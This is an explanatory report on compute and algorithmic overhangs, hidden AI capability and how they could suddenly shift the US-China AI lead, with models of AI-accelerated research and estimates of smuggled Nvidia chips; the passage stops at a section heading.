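# Compute and Algorithmic Overhangs and Sudden Shifts in the AI Lead between States

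## What compute and algorithmic overhangs are

In artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is existing capacity that nobody yet uses for the most capable systems. It can be computer chips busy with other work, methods that would get more out of the chips in place, or finished models that a developer has kept to itself. Overhangs matter to the rivalry between the United States and China because each government has to judge the other's progress from outside. A country that draws on an overhang can advance faster than others would expect from its visible inputs, and a rival that thought it was well ahead may learn of the change late.

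Outside analysts rely mostly on chip counts, spending and released models, and each can miss something. A chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing or how good the software on them is, and a budget doesn't show how much capability the money bought. A released model shows only the minimum its developer can do, because the developer may have a better one it hasn't released. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Lennart Heim, who thinks the US leads on most metrics but adds, "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

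Some of the signals that reach outsiders may be for show. Chinese customs officials reportedly stopped imports of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, and Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that Beijing has reasons to look as if it might be blocking them. It wants Chinese firms to buy domestic chips and Washington to think China can manage without American ones.

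By June 2026, Chinese and Japanese developers had come closer to the best American models faster than intelligence agencies anticipated, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which also quoted President Trump's remark that the US was beating China "by a lot". Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers quite possibly have very good models that they keep private. He gave no evidence, which is consistent with Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) listing China's progress toward frontier models (the most capable ones) among the biggest unknowns in AI security.

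### One stock of chips, three uses

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI models. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a mixed collection of chips in peak arithmetic speed.

Training produces the model. The developer passes enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer or to carry out a long piece of work. Research experiments are smaller runs that test an idea before the developer uses it in a large one. They are easy to overlook when counting chips, but *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, points out that a shortage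 of compute limits them too. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Most of these chips can be switched between jobs, and some jobs need far more chips than others. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman for the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 10,000 chips and that running it takes about eight. If so, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. The commenter adds that the mismatch grows with scale, because a model three times as large needs nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. The chip numbers are an outsider's guess, but they show why the same hardware can provide very different capabilities from one month to the next, with no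 change visible in satellite photographs of the data centre.

### Three reserves

A compute overhang is existing hardware that could quickly be used for much larger training runs or to run many more copies of a model. Suppose a country has a million H100e spread over many firms, and its largest training run uses 50,000. If the government moved half a million to a single project, that project would have ten times the compute of the earlier run without the country buying any new chips. For a training run of that size, the chips would count as an overhang only if engineers could quickly make them work together.

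An algorithmic overhang is capability that existing hardware could deliver if a better method were found or adopted. Discovering a new method may take years, whereas a developer can copy a published or stolen one much faster. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the possible size of such gains with a benchmark problem in production planning. A US presidential advisory council reported in 2010 that computers became 43 million times faster at solving this problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. The example is weaker as evidence that such gains come suddenly, since steady doubling each year would produce about the same algorithmic improvement over fifteen years, and it concerns only one kind of mathematical problem.

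The release gap is the difference between the best model a developer has internally and the best it has made public. Unlike the other reserves, it consists of capability that the developer has already built and can use today. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, but employees had access to it from 24 February, six weeks earlier, according to the company's documentation. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) points out these dates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* but cautions that the staff may have had a different version.

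### How the term changed its meaning

The idea took shape around 2010 among people who expected hardware to keep improving but were unsure that software would. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises a talk that Sandberg and Carl Shulman had just given on this contrast. They argued that if hardware is the limit on AI, the first human-level system will need about the largest computer its builders can afford. Little hardware will be left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for new machines. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving beyond what such a system needs while researchers look for the missing insight. When they find it, this "hardware overhang" will let them run many copies at once, or faster or larger versions. The transition should therefore be more gradual if human-level AI arrives early than if it arrives late. Sandberg supported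 the software view by noting that a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 had not brought anything close to an equal increase in machine intelligence.

Others took up the phrase quickly. The blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than human-level intelligence requires. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a "computing overhang" that would let AIs outnumber humans soon after the software worked. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to "hardware overhang" and added two related terms. Content overhang is ready-made material, such as the internet, that a new system could absorb. Algorithm overhang is a supply of improvements that people have already designed, which Bostrom thought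 possible but perhaps less likely.

*Superintelligence 6*, the notes and discussion of an online reading group on the book, records an early objection. One participant asked why a project's AI would reach human level before it had read the internet, or before the project had bought more hardware if hardware was cheap and useful. Developers would use up such reserves before reaching human level, and each can be used only once. The objection has held up well for content, since language models take in much of the public internet during training. For hardware, it applies better to a single company than to a country, because a company may already be using every chip it can get while other chips in the same country do unrelated work.

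AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the neatest definition of the older sense, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. It also describes the opposite case, again about running models, in which the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, and powerful systems stay rare for a time.

Later writers shifted the emphasis to training, because by then developers were improving models largely by using more compute to train them, and regulators were considering limits on that compute. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts says there is an overhang to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by scaling up training. An overhang in this sense is naturally measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. Stein-Perlman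 wanted to know whether a cap on training would only delay progress or lead to rapid progress once it was lifted.

The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommended that people either define the term whenever they use it or drop it, because it has so many meanings. Its author had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and received several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. A claim that there is enough hardware is meaningless unless it specifies the methods. One reader replied that it still makes sense to ask how likely it is that a few easy insights would cut the compute requirement far below that of the largest training runs. Another listed more uses of the term, including the idea that small or hard-to-observe laboratories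 could make a lot of progress if the overhang is large.

Most of this disagreement comes from using "overhang" for both chips and methods. In this report, "compute overhang" refers only to hardware. It covers both larger training runs and running more copies of a system, since a state could gain from either. The few easy insights the reader mentioned fall under algorithmic overhang. The post also argues that forecasters should consider how much hardware a laboratory uses and could use, rather than the world's total supply. For rivalry between states, the relevant amount falls between a laboratory's hardware and the world's, and consists of whatever a government could bring together under one project, at home or by renting machines abroad.

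### Effective compute

To compare a country that has many chips with one that has good methods, analysts need a common measure. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, relative to a baseline:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the multiplication with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method moves the curve to the left, so a developer reaches the same capability with, say, a quarter of the compute. The efficiency is then 4, and a developer who uses the same amount of compute as before gets a result that would have taken four times as much with the old method. Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, uses the term "physical FLOP" for the compute used and "effective FLOP" for that compute multiplied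 by the efficiency. FLOP are the arithmetic operations that a computer performs.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of physical compute and baseline methods, and a follower has 30 units and an efficiency of 4. The follower has 120 units of effective compute and is ahead, even though it has less than a third of the leader's physical compute. Because physical compute and efficiency multiply, reserves of different kinds compound. A follower that doubled both the chips on its main project and its efficiency would have four times its previous effective compute.

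The formula is a simplification. Epoch AI warns that some methods help large training runs more than small ones, so no single efficiency figure applies at every scale. Much of what people call algorithmic progress (improvements in methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability) may come from better training data. The formula also covers only training, and a method that reduces the compute needed to train a model may not reduce the compute needed to run it.

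### Two ways to state a lead

When a government hears that it is "six months ahead" in AI, the figure can mean two things. The backward-looking lead is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present capability. The forward-looking lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Published figures are usually backward-looking, such as Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The forward-looking figure is a forecast, and scaling01 considers it less certain because it rests on assumptions about the follower's future compute, talent and help from AI itself.

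If progress is steady, the relation between them is simple arithmetic:

backward-looking lead = capability gap ÷ the leader's past rate of progress

forward-looking lead = capability gap ÷ the follower's future rate of progress

Suppose a leader is 12 points ahead of a follower on some scale of capability. If the leader has been gaining 2 points a month, it was at the follower's level six months ago, so the backward-looking lead is six months. If the follower gains 1.5 points a month, it will take eight months to reach the leader's present level, so the forward-looking lead is eight months. If the follower instead draws on an overhang and gains 4 points a month, the forward-looking lead drops to three months, while the backward-looking lead stays at six until a new model comes out. The follower will need longer than that to overtake the leader, because the leader keeps improving in the meantime.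 A release gap causes a different error, since analysts who see only public models misjudge how many points separate the two.

Even the backward-looking figure depends on how an analyst compares models. Developers release models every few weeks or months, and a follower's model rarely matches one of the leader's earlier models exactly. An analyst can compare it with the nearest stronger or weaker model, or fit smooth curves to each country's releases and measure the distance between the curves. scaling01 prefers the curves but concedes that they hide breaks in trend. That weakness matters here because a rival drawing on an overhang would produce such a break.

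### Strategic windows

A strategic window is a period in which a state believes, rightly or wrongly, that acting now will work better than acting later. When Anthropic presented two scenarios for US-China competition in 2028, it wrote that a "window of opportunity" to lock in the American lead might not stay open long. It had in mind tighter controls on chips, action against distillation (training one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one), and faster adoption of AI in democracies. A more alarmed government might consider preventive action, meaning sabotage, attack or coercion intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

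How long a government thinks its window will last depends mainly on the forward-looking lead, which is the figure that a hidden reserve distorts most. An official who was told the lead was eight months, and then learns it may be three, could decide to act now. The same official could just as easily hold back, reasoning that a rival able to hide five months of progress could be hiding more, or could recover quickly from an attack. To judge which reaction the facts would support, the official needs to know how far (in effective compute or capability) and how fast (in weeks or months) a rival could move without any visible new inputs.

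## Theory: how unused capacity could become a sudden jump

A country could turn unused capacity into a sudden advance in four ways. It could concentrate scattered chips on one effort, apply a better method to all its chips at once, run many copies of a finished model, or put those copies to work on AI research. Each takes a different amount of time and faces different obstacles. They also compete for hardware, since a chip can't run a copy of an old model while it is training a new one.

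### How developers divide their compute

The size of the reserve depends on how the chips are used today, which developers rarely publish. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That year it split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, R&D had the larger share.

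Only a small part of R&D compute spending goes to final training runs, which produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that part at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. For the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute spending from stock-market filings and estimated what each released model cost to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%.

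If half of OpenAI's compute goes to R&D and a tenth of that to final runs, final runs use only about 5% of the company's compute. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years. The size of the largest run is also partly a choice. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

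The five developers with the most compute, all American, probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Other chips ran recommendation systems for posts and advertisements, image generators, or smaller developers' models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and used about half of its own machine-learning compute for its cloud business. So the leading state has a large compute overhang too, probably larger than its rival's.

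### Concentrating scattered chips

Suppose the leading country has 10 units of compute and its rival has 2, and each puts 10% into its largest training run. The leader's run is five times the size of the rival's. If the rival then raises its share to 50%, it can match the leader's run without buying more chips. If it also finds a training method three times as efficient, its run will have three times the leader's effective compute until the leader responds.

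| Situation | Leader's largest run | Rival's largest run | Leader : rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use 10% of their compute | 1 | 0.2 | 5 : 1 |
| Rival moves to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Rival's method becomes three times as efficient | 1 | 3 | 1 : 3 |
| Leader moves to 50%, keeps its old method | 5 | 3 | 5 : 3 |
| Leader copies the method, stays at 10% | 3 | 3 | 1 : 1 |
| Leader does both | 15 | 3 | 5 : 1 |

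The rival's advantage is temporary because the leader has the same options and more chips. But Epoch AI supposes that a new training run takes about three months, so a leader that learned of the change only when the rival released its model would be behind for at least that long.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Across past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, the rival's move from 10% to 50% would add about 10 points and the better method another 7. The total is slightly more than the 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and its later Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate assumes that the rival uses the extra compute as well as past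 developers did, but those developers usually had time to work up to each new size.

A developer can add a lot of existing hardware within months. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e, from the rival developer xAI. Anthropic's compute spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of the year, according to reports cited by Epoch AI, to $5.6 billion in the second, according to the company's share prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Higher prices may explain some of the increase.

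However, Colossus 1 was already a working cluster, and chips spread across many owners are harder to combine. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so a slow network slows them down. Denain and Wu assume that the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, reaches 15 to 35% of its peak speed in ordinary training, a lower range than usual because it has slower connections and memory. If pooling scattered chips cut a project from 35% to 15%, the rival's fivefold increase would shrink to about twofold. Combining different makes of chip adds to the difficulty. Forlini reports that Anthropic needed years to build software that distributes its work over four families of chips. That software only has to decide which job runs where, which is easier than training a single model on all those chips.

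Chips already running have electricity where they are, but a single large site needs all its electricity in one place. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts for their 1.7 million H100e. At that ratio, a project with half a million H100e would need about half a gigawatt, and more if its chips were less efficient. New sites can also meet local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

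A rival could avoid some of these problems by training for longer on the chips it has. Extending a run from three months to nine would triple its compute but delay the model by six months. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, so the room to extend runs is shrinking.

The rival's most serious loss may be the experiments it gives up. A follower may need fewer of them, since it can see what worked for the leader. If so, we would expect followers to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to, although its share is close to OpenAI's if its video models are excluded. Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu regard three companies as too few to support a conclusion. Even MiniMax used more than three quarters of its R&D compute outside final runs, so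 putting 50% of a whole country's compute into one run looks like an emergency measure. A government could keep it up for one model, but the next model would be worse for lack of experiments.

### Applying a better method to every chip

Unlike chips, software costs almost nothing to copy, so a better method can reach a whole country's hardware at once. A method that reduces the compute needed to run finished models lets a developer get more work out of the same chips as soon as engineers install it, while one that reduces the compute needed for training helps only after a new training run.

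In the example above, the method multiplies the rival's compute by three whatever the size of the run. Methods that work best in large runs would help it less. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of efficiency and training compute) × training compute

Suppose the leader has 10 units of training compute, the rival has 2, and both have an efficiency of 2, giving the leader a capability of 20 and the rival 4. If efficiency then triples to 6 for both, the leader's capability rises to 60, but the rival's stays at 4 because the rival has too little compute to benefit. If methods worked like this, an algorithmic overhang would be of little use to a country without a compute overhang as well.

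Past progress may be a poor guide to what a rival short of chips could do, because developers have had plenty of compute and may have looked mainly for methods that use it. A country short of chips has more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and Cunningham and colleagues think it might find them.

Data is another limit, and it affects how quickly the leader can catch up again. The leader may need only a description to copy a training technique, but if the improvement is a large collection of carefully made practice problems, the leader has to steal them or make its own. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, because a company that knows a method exists still has to find out how to make it work.

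### Running many copies

A country can get more from a finished model by running more copies of it, without another training run. Each copy fits on a small group of chips, so slow links between data centres hardly matter, and the chips that serve customers are already set up to run copies. If OpenAI had taken back the half of its compute that served customers in 2025, and each copy needed eight H100e (an outsider's guess for GPT-4), it could have run roughly 100,000 more copies for its own purposes. Newer models may need more chips per copy. Paying customers would lose their service, and a rival would notice.

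A hundred thousand copies aren't equivalent to a much more intelligent model, although there is some exchange between number and quality. Cunningham and colleagues write it as

effective AI labour = number of copies × capability^γ

where the exponent γ (gamma) states how much quality counts relative to number. Earlier estimates imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 when capability is measured on an exponential version of the ECI scale. By that formula, doubling the number of copies is worth about 2 to 5 ECI points. The estimates are old and combine two studies of different tasks, so it would be unwise to extend them to a hundredfold increase.

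An experiment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, suggests that the benefit can run out early. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had already made a lot of progress. The agents found improvements cheaply at first. After a few thousand dollars per run they found almost nothing more, while human work kept producing gains at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Work that divides into independent pieces, such as checking thousands of programs for security flaws, should benefit more from extra copies. A country could therefore gain a sudden advantage in cyber operations without getting any closer to a better model.

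### Using the copies to speed up research

If the copies can do AI research, their discoveries produce better models, which do better research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would keep accelerating even if the developer added no more researchers or chips.

They express each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

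return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the rate at which methods become more efficient divided by the rate at which research inputs grow. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Assuming better methods raise capability just as extra compute does, the response of capability to efficiency is 6.5, the slope used earlier. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

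Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the true figure is 9% per point. They took a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had multiplied their productivity by four, and spread that gain over the 16 points of progress since February 2025. The loop's strength is then about 0.6. At that strength, progress would slow if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing.

That conclusion is less certain than the calculation suggests. The fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would weaken the loop. But the paper also lists an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year, not threefold. That change alone would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models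 had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's contribution to research is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even without it, they expect what they call growth spurts. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that part ten times as efficient, training needs 55% as much compute as before, an overall efficiency gain of 1.8 times. Even if that part no longer needed any compute, the gain would be only a factor of 2. From outside, such a spurt could look like the start of a runaway acceleration, and then it would stop. A rival government might have to decide what to do before it could tell which of the two was happening.

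The copies also need chips to test their ideas. Experiments already take most R&D compute, and nobody knows how far clever researchers can make up for running fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive. The question matters more for a rival with few chips, which would have to divide them between running the copies, testing their ideas and training the next model. If experiments are essential, the country with more compute should gain more from automated research, and the existing lead would widen.

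Acceleration might also be narrow. AI may get much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly elsewhere. A state could then have a large lead in software but very little lead in work that depends on judgement or physical tests.

### How fast the last stretch could be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that AI accelerates AI research and works out what that would mean for competing laboratories. His scale of capability runs from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months. The pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute devoted to research, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. The same compute is ten times as productive at the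 end of the scale as at the start.

At full speed, with half of its compute in research, a laboratory covers the whole scale in 18 months. The first half takes 15 months and the second only 3. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the numbers are an illustration rather than a prediction.

Gan models identical laboratories, but his equations also show how a rival would progress if it started at the same point with a fifth of the research compute. It would need about 28 months to reach the end of the capability scale. In month 15, the leader would be halfway along the scale and the rival would be at 16%. Three months later, the leader would be finished and the rival would be at 22%. The capability gap would have more than doubled, but a government that tracked only the lead in time would miss this, because that lead would have grown only from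 about nine months to ten.

Reallocating compute has less effect here than in the example of a single training run, because progress grows with the square root of research compute. A rival that put five times as much compute into research would progress about 2.2 times as fast. Cutting research has a similarly weak effect. A laboratory that halves its research share, from 50% to 25%, finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this small partly because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

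### Reserves that build up during a pause

Chips also accumulate while a law or an agreement restricts developers. In a post for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of a laboratory that stops scaling up its training runs and later resumes. In one, progress after the pause continues at the old rate, so a year's pause leaves the laboratory a year behind where it would have been. In the other, the laboratory immediately catches up to where it would have been.

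He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two, but doesn't know where. Immediate catch-up is unrealistic because developers learn from each run. A run of 10^28 operations will go better if the same team did one of 10^27 a year earlier. A laboratory that keeps improving its models also earns more revenue, attracts investors and researchers, collects useful data and gets better tools for its own work. A paused laboratory loses some of these advantages, but chips continue to get cheaper and more plentiful, so it could restart with more computing power than it had before.

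Gan's equations give one possible estimate of how much a pause would delay a laboratory. If it pauses for twelve months at the start of the scale, its compute quadruples and its pace doubles. After resuming, it finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, so the year's pause delays it by only about 5 months. The equations leave out the experience the laboratory loses by pausing, so the true delay would probably be longer.

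A pause leads to a jump only if it ends suddenly. Stein-Perlman mentions several ways this could happen: a rule might expire, a court might strike it down, or the government might become alarmed by progress abroad. In the last case, rumours that a rival has unused capacity could be enough to make the leader use its own.

A strict agreement could create an even larger reserve. Gan calculates that three laboratories following the common rule that is best for their joint interests would take 69 months instead of 18, and would put only 0.06% of their compute into research, using nearly all their chips to serve customers. A laboratory that secretly went back to 50% would have about 800 times as much research compute as the rule allowed, and would advance almost thirty times as fast by the square-root formula. The formula is unlikely to hold over such a large change, because the laboratory would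 have spent years running hardly any experiments that could teach it how to use the chips.

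## Chip counts: smuggled processors

A government can only redirect chips within its reach, so an estimate of China's compute overhang has to start with how many chips China has. Company accounts give a fair idea of how many it has bought legally or made itself. They don't include smuggled chips, and an official who leaves those out may greatly underestimate China's compute.

### What the rules forbid

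Before October 2022, American export controls covered chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies such as Huawei. That month the Commerce Department restricted advanced AI chips as a class, based on how fast they do arithmetic and exchange data with other chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes what followed. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 in China, so it designed the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast but had slower connections to other chips. The department barred those in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but enough memory bandwidth to run trained models well.

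In April 2025 the Commerce Department also required a licence for the H20. It relaxed that rule in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December President Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200. Two months later a department official told Congress that Nvidia hadn't sold any, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Throughout 2024 and 2025, then, Chinese buyers could get the best chips for training large models (the H100, H200 and newer B200) into the country only by smuggling.

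### Counting from the export side

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) makes two separate estimates for 2024 and 2025, one of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and one of chips reaching users in China. The totals should be about the same, because every smuggled chip has to pass through both points. Both estimates include only chips that physically entered China, so they exclude those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

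The diversion estimate begins with public allegations from indictments and newspaper investigations. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for about 90% of the H100e, and the other ten total about 28,000 H100e.

The larger case, at 141,000 H100e, involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses three people, including Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, of conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers to buyers in China. Liaw denies the charges. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to an intermediary company and that most of the servers it ordered ended up in China, but they specify only $510 million worth as having arrived there, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

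The evidence for the other large case, at 111,000 H100e, is weaker. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

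Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, assuming that about 80% of what they describe is accurate. It also raises the total to allow for smuggling that neither reporters nor investigators have noticed. To account for uncertainty, it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number from a plausible range and recalculates the total. The median total is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

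### The detection rate

The second correction matters most. A calculation by hand with the middle of each range shows why. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100e, and 80% of that is about 150,000. Dividing by the share of smuggling that comes to light gives the total:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
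|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. A higher detection rate implies fewer undetected chips, so the discrepancy affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate.

Neither version is based on data about chips. Epoch AI took the median from research on other offences, in which authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace that person's earlier sales through records. That reasoning is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to sellers who have never been caught. Because two cases make up nearly the whole list, the true detection rate depends heavily on whether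 another one or two operations of that size have gone unnoticed.

A reliable detection rate would reduce the uncertainty more than any court verdict could. Varying the detection rate alone changes the total by a factor of eight. By comparison, the 25% row would fall from 600,000 to about 430,000 if none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, and rise to about 780,000 if all of them did.

### Counting from the market in China

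Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers there advertise and talk to reporters. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One dealer told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

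Epoch AI estimated resales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It put the number of dealers in 2024 at 38 to 150 and annual sales per dealer at 204 to 12,000 chips. Near the middle of those ranges (on a logarithmic scale), 75 dealers would sell about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total. The simulation tends to give a higher total, because a very large dealer raises it far more than a small one lowers it.

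The figures for 2025 are less certain, since fewer reporters counted dealers that year. Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July, while the US was blocking the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of chips in those three months, and that one dealer handled almost $400 million worth.

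Some buyers arrange their own imports outside this market. Epoch AI guesses that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers (90% interval: 57 to 96%) and scales up its total to include the rest. Its median estimate of the total is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Blending the two

The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gave the diversion side more weight because indictments contain specific quantities, but the combined median is still closer to the resale figure. This is because Epoch AI averaged a random draw from each side, and both sides have a long tail of very high values. A high draw from either side raises the average a lot, which pushes up the median.

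Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent. But five small cases appear on both lists, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* traced to Chinese dealers may be the same ones that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, but its interval leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000. It also warns that the sum of the public allegations is not a minimum, since most are unproven and some of the chips may never have arrived.

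### Two other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, made the first detailed estimate. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also simulated the flow, dividing it into small purchases through resellers and large ones through cloud companies. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

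ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100e were smuggled across both years, with a 90% interval of 193,500 to 1.345 million. The estimate takes into account the Supermicro indictment of March 2026.

| H100e smuggled (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (193,500–1.345 million) |
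| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.289 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.593 million) |

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different mixes of chips. CNAS assumed that about a third of the 2024 chips were A100s, each worth roughly a third of an H100. ChinaTalk used the CNAS chip count but treated every chip as an H100, so its 2024 figure in H100e is higher. For 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate is 280,000 chips, about 30% more than ChinaTalk's 216,000. In H100e the difference is over 50%, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100.

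The three intervals overlap, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates share inputs. ChinaTalk's total contains the CNAS figure, and its simulation for 2025 follows the CNAS approach. Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and their sales in 2024 from CNAS. For 2025, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both rely on the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* report. If newspapers in 2024 overestimated how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are too high. Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its public data on chip ownership on 30 April 2026, so a later count of China's compute based on those data can't be used to check the estimate.

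One new case can change an estimate of smuggling considerably. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025 before news of the indictment and 312,000 afterwards. The 30% increase reflected new evidence of smuggling that had already happened.

### Cases since April 2026

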